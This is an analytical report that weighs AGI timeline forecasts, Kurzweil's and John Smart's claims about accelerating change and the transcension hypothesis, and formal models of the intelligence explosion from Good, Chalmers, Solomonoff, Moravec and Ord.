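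By then, some executives thought the milestone had passed. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model that month, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

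Most forecasters still place the milestone in the future, and they define it in different ways:

- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its latest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his odds in November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.
- Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a range of two to three years, which Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026).
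- The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date forward from 2031, a change covered by Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'*.
- Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be graded, compares the annual *State of AI Report* with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
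|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Passing the Turing test; human-level intelligence | By 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
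| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| LEAP | AI better than top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

Kurzweil's date looked extreme to many critics in 2005 but is now among the later ones in the table. However, the dates refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's first milestone concerns AI research alone, and a system could reach it while still being worse than people at other work. Hassabis has proposed a much harder test than the Turing test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

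Differing definitions explain only part of the range. LEAP's median date is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's date for its second milestone, even though LEAP's milestone is in some ways easier, since it leaves out a tenth of the work and doesn't require beating the very best experts. The cost limit may explain a little of the gap, but most of it must be real disagreement about the pace of progress.

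LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before much of the year's news. Recent experience also favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were much too slow and AI experts somewhat too slow. Company leaders were slightly too fast, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd, who has long argued that AGI could come soon, also marked his own forecasts as too slow.

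The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. Its scenario *AI 2027* made dated predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. The group has nevertheless moved its forecasts earlier. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier, and the November update moved them sharply earlier.

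The group changed its forecast in November mainly because of an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. Under even the group's most aggressive August model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause could make the date wrong without showing that the group had misjudged the technology.

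### The singularity by 2045

Kurzweil's second central date is around 2045, when he expects the Singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he defines it as the point when nanotechnology connects human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying their computing power millions of times. He writes that "we have kept on schedule".

Kurzweil's evidence that he is on schedule is mostly about cheaper computing, better AI and cheaper genome sequencing. Those trends don't measure how close anyone is to connecting a brain to the cloud with nanotechnology. In the 2002 talk, he expected billions of robots no larger than blood cells to be communicating with neurons inside people's brains by 2029. Nothing like that exists, and his predictions about biology and very small hardware have been his least accurate. The AI forecasts for 2027 to 2029 therefore do little to support his 2045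 date for the Singularity as he defines it.

He has not softened the idea. In November 2026 he told *Fortune*, for the article *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, that machines are a way of "expanding who we are" and that the expansion will be exponential, but he gave no date.

### Good, Vinge and the sceptics

Nobody built Good's ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He had given it only better-than-even odds, so the failed prediction counts slightly against him. He was right to expect very large neural networks to be important.

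Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in March 2023. Nobody had created it by then, though "the means" is vague enough to argue about. His wider window, from 2005 to 2030, is still open, and several of the forecasts in the table fall inside it. He expected hardware performance to level off if he was wrong. The speed of individual processors did stall in the early 2000s, but computing power per dollar kept rising.

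The sceptics are harder to score because many of them gave no dates. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Kurzweil's predictions alongside arguments by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Dreyfus doubted that programs following explicit rules could match human skill. He was largely right about such programs, but today's systems learn from examples. Searle argued that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. His argument doesn't predict what computers will be able to do, so no achievement by a machine can refute it.

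Kapor's side of the bet is testable but still undecided, and the 2045 date that Allen and Greaves doubted is even further away. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), wrote that superhuman AI is 20 years away, "like fusion power". Fusion has been predicted to be 20 years away for decades, so it is unclear whether he would accept 2046 as a deadline.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a better example. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050, and promised to grade them every year, beginning with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. He grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil does, but readers can check each grade against the original prediction.

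### What a correct date would prove

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a forecast that many experts thought absurd. But its arrival would be weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns, because he derived only the hardware date from that law. The software came mostly from large neural networks, not from the brain research he had favoured.

A correct prediction supports a theory only if the prediction would have been less likely to come true if the theory were false. Suppose human-level AI would have a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2029 if the law were true, and a 50 percent chance under a rival explanation, in which companies spent enormous sums on a method that happened to work. If AI then arrived on time, the odds in favour of the law would rise by a factor of only 1.2 (60/50). Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now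 put the probability that the law is true at about 55 percent.

The law's supporters would also have to count its failures. Kurzweil used the same reasoning to predict that computers would disappear by 2009, that lifespans would be rising rapidly by 2012, and that there would be robots in the brain by 2029. If AI is the only big prediction to come true on time, the reason is probably something particular to AI.

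A missed date is not strong evidence against a theory either. Good was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on when someone built the first one.

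## John Smart's account of accelerating change

Kurzweil's measurements come almost entirely from information technology, but John Smart thinks acceleration is a property of the universe. He thinks it began billions of years before there were people and probably happens on every planet with intelligent life. If he is right, there is a general reason why new paradigms kept appearing in computing, which Kurzweil's chain of S-curves does not provide.

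Smart started the Acceleration Studies Foundation in 2003 to study accelerating change. It held three conferences at Stanford University between 2003 and 2005. The first was about acceleration as a universal process, the second about the metaverse (the meeting of physical and virtual worlds), and the third about artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation (using machines to make people more capable). After other singularity organisations appeared, the foundation returned to research. In 2008 Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal founded a scholarly community, Evo-Devo Universe, which became the Evo-Devo Institute in 2024.

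### Moving inward

According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, the most complex systems change ever faster because they keep moving inward, through "densification" and "dematerialization". In densification, the important processes become smaller and closer together, so signals travel shorter distances and each cycle takes less time. In dematerialization, information replaces physical action, as when an engineer tests a bridge in a simulation before building it.

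Smart uses the term STEM compression for the physical trend in which systems do more computation with less space, time, energy and matter. The trend does not require machines that design better machines, so evidence for it supports accelerating change but has little bearing on an intelligence explosion.

Smart compares stars with computers by the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, a measure he borrows from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson prefers it to information content as a measure of complexity.

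| System | Power | Mass | Watts per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 2 × 10³³ grams | 0.0000002 |
| Human brain | 20 watts | 1,400 grams | 0.014 |
| Processor chip (silicon only) | 100 watts | 1 gram | 100 |

A gram of brain handles about 75,000 times as much power as a gram of Sun, and a gram of chip about 7,000 times as much as a gram of brain. The three appeared in that order, as Smart's account requires. But the filament of an old 60-watt light bulb, which computes nothing, weighs about a fiftieth of a gram and so handles 3,000 watts per gram. The measure can also conflict with STEM compression. If an engineer halves the power a chip needs to do the same work, the chip becomes more efficient, but its energy flow per gram also halves.

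The foundation makes the more testable claim that technological performance improves fastest where miniaturisation and virtualisation are fastest. That would explain why chips have improved so much more than airliners, which must be large enough to hold passengers. The foundation is still seeking money for a project to study why technologies improve at such different rates.

### How universal is the acceleration?

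For most of its history, the universe as a whole changed more and more slowly, because expansion and cooling made each step take longer than the last. According to Evo-Devo Universe, the first atomic nuclei formed within minutes, the first atoms after about 300,000 years, the first stars after about 100 million years and the first galaxies after about a billion. But Smart's community argues that, from the first galaxies onwards, energy flow was accelerating locally in a small subset of systems.

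Evolution on Earth did not clearly accelerate at first either. By the same account, cyanobacteria took about 1.5 billion years to evolve from earlier microbes, complex cells took another billion, and a "boring billion" or more followed. The site calls the acceleration "quite robust" only from the appearance of the first large animals about 575 million years ago, which covers the last 4 percent of the universe's history.

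The local version of the claim is hard to test. If the "leading edge" means whichever systems are becoming complex fastest, it will always seem to be accelerating, because any system that stalls is no longer counted. Stars that burn steadily for ten billion years and bacteria that have stayed simple are left out. Kurzweil's milestone plot has a similar weakness. Evo-Devo Universe acknowledges that the choice of transitions "can be arbitrary" and recommends that researchers try many definitions. That would help if they chose the systems before knowing which ones accelerated.

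### Huebner's declining trend

Huebner (2005), a physicist at a US naval weapons centre, disputed the claim that innovation is accelerating. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, he took 7,198 important events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. By this measure, innovation per head rose until the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth. The curve he fitted to the data peaks in 1873. He also counted US patents per resident, which peaked in 1916.

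Huebner concluded that technology was nearing an "economic limit", beyond which further advances are physically possible but not worth their cost. He estimated that the world had reached 85 percent of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038. Those percentages depend on his choice to fit a bell curve to the rate of innovation. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one always implies a limit to technology, even if none exists.

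The fall depends heavily on dividing by population, which grew 3.77-fold during the twentieth century. If the number of important inventions per year had doubled in that time, innovation per head would still have fallen by almost half. Huebner agrees that the twentieth century produced more innovations in total than the nineteenth. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of the world's population. Huebner's finding therefore concerns the average person's productivity, whereas Smart and Kurzweil describe technology as a whole.

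Smart published a review of the paper, and users quoted it on the discussion site MetaFilter (stbalbach, 2005, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*). Smart found in newer patent data that patents per head were back to 95 percent of their peak, which he dated to 1914. Reason (2005) reported that, on Huebner's figures, the rate had recovered to only 75 percent by 1999. Smart also argued that innovation was moving inside machines, where users do not notice it, but Huebner disagreed, according to Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005). Smart suggested that human innovation may naturally level off as people become richer, satisfy their needs and turn to personal growth.

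The patent figure weakens Huebner's case but does little to support Smart's. If innovation had accelerated for ninety years, the rate should have been far above its old peak, but it was still slightly below it. Hidden innovation is plausible, since a modern car contains a lot of software its driver never sees, but Smart would need a way to measure it. In his suggestion about satisfied needs, Smart largely concedes Huebner's point about human inventors and attributes the acceleration to machines.

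Patent counts are a poor measure for either side, because they give a trivial gadget the same weight as the telephone. The World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018) describes an algorithm that rates the influence of patents issued between 1840 and 2010 by comparing their texts. A simple count per person, by contrast, looks flat. Huebner's side has since gained some support from a study in *Nature* of 3.9 million patents and 45 million papers, which found a drop of at least 90 percent in innovation since the Second World War, according to Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation*. But the study measured how far the average paper or patent broke with earlier work, and that average can fall while the total number of breakthroughs holds steady.

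Huebner offered a second explanation, that people were reaching the limits of the human brain. In that case, he wrote, inventions such as artificial intelligence might raise the rate again. This part of his paper is compatible with Smart's view, and even with an intelligence explosion.

### What an embryo can predict

Smart expects acceleration on other planets because he thinks the universe develops somewhat like an organism. The idea comes from evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how the growth of organisms shapes and limits their evolution. In Smart's usage, evolutionary processes create new information and lead to varied, unpredictable results, while developmental processes preserve information and lead to the same results each time. Identical twins, for example, grow the same organs in the same order but have different fingerprints.

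Smart's *Evo Devo Universe?* (2008), a chapter in a NASA book edited by Dick and Lupisella, applies this distinction to the universe. On this view, intelligence and technology are like the organs and appear on any sufficiently Earthlike planet, while the particular species, languages and inventions are like the fingerprints. Smart draws on the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that universes reproduce with small variations in their physical constants. If they do, selection could have tuned ours to produce complexity reliably, as it tuned the genes that guide an embryo.

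Biology offers some evidence for predictable outcomes. Burrowing and gliding mammals that evolved separately in Australia and elsewhere look alike, which suggests that physics and ecology allow only a limited number of good designs. However, those animals shared a planet and a distant ancestor that was already a mammal. Biologists can predict how an embryo will grow because they have seen many others grow, but nobody has watched another universe, or even another planet with life, go through its stages. The foundation itself says that science "has yet to validate" the processes it proposes.

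### The transcension hypothesis

Smart uses his account to answer the Fermi paradox, which is that the Galaxy is old enough for a spacefaring civilisation to have crossed it many times over, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. In his transcension hypothesis, Smart proposes that advanced civilisations turn inward, computing in ever smaller and denser systems until they end up in something like a black hole, the densest object that physics allows.

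Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, adds that civilisations in such places might "instantly" connect with one another and compare what each has learned. "Instantly" has some basis in general relativity, because clocks run slower near a black hole and billions of years could pass outside during what felt like a short wait. Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) classes the hypothesis as a variety of an older answer to the paradox, in which civilisations turn into something outsiders would not recognise. It traces that answer to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

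In his 2012 paper on the hypothesis, Smart proposes tests for astronomers. As each civilisation passes through its own singularity, visible evidence of its planet and atmosphere should disappear. Older civilisations should lie in an inner ring of the Galaxy's habitable zone, so planets with signs of life should be much rarer there than farther out.

Neither result would settle the matter. A planet could fall silent because its inhabitants had destroyed themselves. Life could be rarer in the inner ring because stars there are closer together, which exposes more planets to nearby exploding stars. The tests would also take a long time. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory will look for signs of life on nearby planets, and the inner ring is thousands of light years away.

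The hypothesis also assumes that efficient computing turns a civilisation inward, but dense computers still need energy, and the search for energy can lead a civilisation to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, which would carry about 120 kilowatts of computing and solar panels about 70 metres across. The company has spoken of launching up to a million of them. These are only plans, but they combine some of the densest computing people can build with an expansion into space. An industry can grow while the technology it uses shrinks, so a trend in efficiency does not determine whether a society expands or turns inward.

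### One exception would be enough

The transcension hypothesis explains the silence only if almost no civilisation expands. If a thousand civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy and each has a 99 percent chance of turning inward, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Smart would have to reply that development is more reliable than that. Evo-Devo Universe gives the example of pregnancy, in which the miscarriage rate falls from 40 percent in week 1 to 0.1 percent in week 42. But even if only 0.1 percent of civilisations expanded, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one in a group of a thousand would do so. The miscarriage rate is an imperfect guide to the rate of expansion, because an embryo that fails to develop dies, and a civilisation that failed to transcend might also die rather than expand.

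Ivliev shows how little effort a civilisation would need to send probes to other stars. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach every star system within about 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. A civilisation that turned inward could therefore still send probes while devoting most of its effort to dense computing at home.

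Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation with such abilities arose within reach of the Solar System. That goes somewhat too far, since today's telescopes could easily miss a dormant ten-kilogram object in the asteroid belt. There may also be no Fermi paradox to solve. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, whose argument Ivliev summarises, hold that we know so little about how life begins that humanity could plausibly be alone. If so, astronomers would find no signs of other civilisations, whether or not advanced civilisations turn inward.

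### Smart on advanced AI and its values

In a recent interview on the podcast *The Trajectory*, John Smart described artificial general intelligence as a "meta-system transition" comparable to the emergence of cells or brains. He expects such transitions to bring huge jumps in speed and in the ability to model the world. He therefore expects the kind of minds an intelligence explosion would produce, but sees them as a stage of development that was always likely to come. He gives no rate at which AI improves AI, so his argument cannot show whether the transition will take a year or a century.

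In his 2021 essay, Smart wrote that postbiological life is inevitable on Earthlike planets and will probably be more ethical and empathic than biological life could ever be. He reasons that networks last longer than individuals, and that ethics and empathy hold human networks together and grow stronger as those networks become more complex. As evidence he cites histories by Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, who argue that people have become more constrained to behave well. He admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

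A commenter named Alex objected that culture, more than development, determines how people behave, and that a climate disaster could undo centuries of moral progress, as the fall of Rome had. Smart replied that adults everywhere are more predictable than children, and that Rome's fall was not much of a fall for the wider network. The first reply confuses predictability with goodness, since an adult can be predictably cruel. The second makes the theory difficult to refute, because it is hard to think of an event that would count as a setback for the network if the fall of Rome does not.

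Smart also gives AI designers a part in shaping the outcome. In his newsletter *Natural Alignment*, as summarised in Reletter's *A biomicry approach to designing safer, more ethical, and loyal AI systems*, he predicts that they will increasingly have to copy the methods of biology. He recommends building AI agents with healthy emotions, developing those into empathy and shared ethics, and relying on "immunity under selection". But selection favours whatever helps an agent survive and spread. It produced empathy in animals that depend on one another, but also parasites such as tapeworms. An AI system that did not need people would be under little selection pressure to care about them.

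Participants at the 2010 conference where Smart first presented the transcension hypothesis to an academic audience also debated whether to send messages to other stars. The astronomer Alexander Zaitsev had already been sending them without asking anyone, because he believed that anyone able to receive them would be morally better than humans. Smart largely shares that belief, but he sided with the writer David Brin, who wanted an international debate before anyone sent more.

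## The intelligence explosion argument and its mathematics

The mechanism in the argument for an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. John Smart, by contrast, expects superhuman machines to appear as a stage of development and gives no mechanism by which one machine leads to a better one.

### Good's argument in premises

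Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already predicted such an "explosion" six years before his famous paper, and thought it might lead to Utopia or to human extinction. By 1965, when Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, the reasoning had four steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
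2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine can do the same again, so intelligence explodes.

People were able to design the machine, so the machine, if it is a better designer than they are, can design a better one. But this reasoning supports only one improvement. An explosion requires the improvements to continue without shrinking too fast.

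Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which part they reject. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are:

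- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

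### Equivalence: can people build human-level AI?

Chalmers gave two reasons to accept the equivalence premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose objected that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do. Chalmers replied that the argument doesn't need an algorithm. If the brain relies on unusual physical processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. He set aside John Searle's objection about understanding by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that only appeared superintelligent would still transform the world.

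In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Most of the forecasters compared earlier in this report now expect it well before 2040, so equivalence is the easiest of the three premises to accept.

### Extension: can the method go further?

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software is no more extendible, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. It would be a strange coincidence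 if evolution had stopped near the maximum possible intelligence, though an opponent could argue that it did.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, attacked this premise in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human abilities, and even a gifted person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He added that if the brain mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't.

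Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, only skill at particular problems.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the theorem averages over every possible world, and in most of them the past doesn't help predict the future. In such a world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is still as likely to land tails as heads. The real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. A rule that counts heads and tails can learn any coin's bias, but a person can also notice that a sequence alternates. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and machines could have more of it than people.

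Yudkowsky replied to the point about high IQs that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. The smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that no human could build one. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

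These replies refute the claim that environment sets a fixed ceiling at human level. They are less effective against a weaker version of Chollet's point, that learning can go only as fast as the environment responds. AlphaGo Zero's environment ran entirely on a computer, and every game ended with a clear result. Much of programming and mathematics is similar, since a computer can check the answer. But a new drug takes years to test in people, however intelligent its designer is.

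### Amplification: do the gains keep coming?

The amplification premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first one. If the gains instead are 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, halving each time, every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. Good's argument doesn't show which of these would happen.

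Chalmers thought gains might even grow, because small differences in ability can lead to large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This single comparison shows that a threshold of ability exists, but not how returns to ability change far above it.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that returns to research normally diminish because researchers find the easy ideas first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept spending more on research as research productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad concluded that people who predict sustained, accelerating growth in machine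 intelligence need very strong evidence and have not supplied it.

He is right about the burden of proof, but the chip example is less damaging than it looks. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they did so about 21 times over the same period. Now imagine that the researchers had been programs running on those chips. Each doubling of capacity would have doubled the research workforce, when only about a fifth of a doubling was needed to keep up the pace. Progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. (This assumes that programs could have done all the work, including building the factories.)

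A different objection is that self-improvement runs into bottlenecks. In the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but argued that improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. Vinding (2020) made a similar point about AI in *When Machines Improve Machines*, arguing that even a million times as many software designers would soon need more hardware and energy, so the question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

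Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would cancel much of the gain from faster thinking. He suggested that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, but it would hardly stay the same. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson avoid part of Vinding's objection by considering only software improvements. Better algorithms and training methods can run on existing chips, so progress need not depend on new factories, though hardware would still limit the number of experiments.

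Chalmers also worried that a machine might get better and better at programming without improving at science or diplomacy, so that the explosion would be real but narrow. He thought that if anything stopped an explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they doubted that the US government would intervene, because that would make a foreign power more likely to produce one first.

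### The standard equation

Proportionality is a claim about how fast capability grows at each level of capability, so it can be written as an equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August, begins with the usual one:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of the AI system's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r determines how much progress speeds up as capability increases. This is the equation X′ = gX^φ from the start of the report with different letters.

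Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so r determines how the doubling time changes. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

| r | Type of growth | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 1,024-fold increase | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | Never |
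| 1 | Exponential | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years | About year 15 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Half as long | Just under 2 years | Year 2 |

Only an exponent above 1 leads to infinity, and the difference can be hard to spot early on. When r is 1.1, the second doubling is only about 25 days shorter than the first.

Hyperbolic growth also comes mostly at the end. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad criticises, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months. If intelligence instead grew exponentially, doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which Thorstad considers too slow for an explosion.

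### Where r comes from

To see why r might be above 1, Ord starts with an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

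The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". If β is 0.5, each doubling of the level of technology cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29 percent, unless the number of researchers grows.

With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β. Since β is positive, r is below 1 and growth fades. Jones attributed steady technological growth to a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

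AI changes the equation because technology can now supply the researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the amount of computing power devoted to research. If AI does all the work, the effective number of researchers is

L = CA

Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

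If C stays constant, δC^λ is also constant and takes the place of k. The result is the standard equation with

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers each improvement provides more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding the next one. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and growth speeds up. If the two numbers are swapped, r is 0.8 and growth slows down. In the chip example, β is roughly a fifth of λ. Researchers have also tried to estimate r for AI software, where the data are much poorer.

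Nobody knows whether λ would be the same for machines as for people. Yudkowsky thinks human groups combine their brains very inefficiently. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) suggested that a machine's scientific output would grow much more than proportionally with its capacity, because its parts could share everything they knew. That would put λ above 1, which Jones's model does not allow. But thousands of copies of one program might all try the same bad idea, which would lower λ.

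Ord also points out that this A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Such an explosion could produce a million researchers as good as today's best without producing one mind far beyond them. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.

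### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Computer scientists were working on similar equations before economists were. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI research, modelled AI systems that speed up the improvement of computers. He let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community equal to 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on AI. The two assumptions are:

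dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

In words, spending adds machine researchers, and computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set a at 0.173 so that, with people alone, the cost of computing halves every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the equation behaves like the standard one with r = 2, and c reaches infinity for any positive level of spending. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, this takes about 5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5.

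Like Sandberg, Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He called it "a bit high" and expected at least hundredfold growth over the 11 years.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, the speed at time t is −1/t, which goes to infinity as t approaches zero from below. If both contribute, speed appears to grow exponentially for a long time and then shoots up.

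Hans Moravec thought his assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how well the singularity survived. It disappeared when he made speed proportional to knowledge, as Kurzweil assumed, but returned when he made speed proportional to knowledge squared. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) then calculated when the singularity arrives for different exponents in the standard equation. In his units, knowledge reaches infinity at time 1 with an exponent of 2, and at time 100 with an exponent of 1.01.

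### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's first result is that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. The standard equation excludes this possibility because of its particular form. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, growth is doubly exponential and never reaches infinity. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Kurzweil preferred the same formula because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In a continuous model, though, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and even slight diminishing returns would take growth out of that range.

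Ord's second result makes that range much wider. In a differential equation model, every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test a new version before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time.

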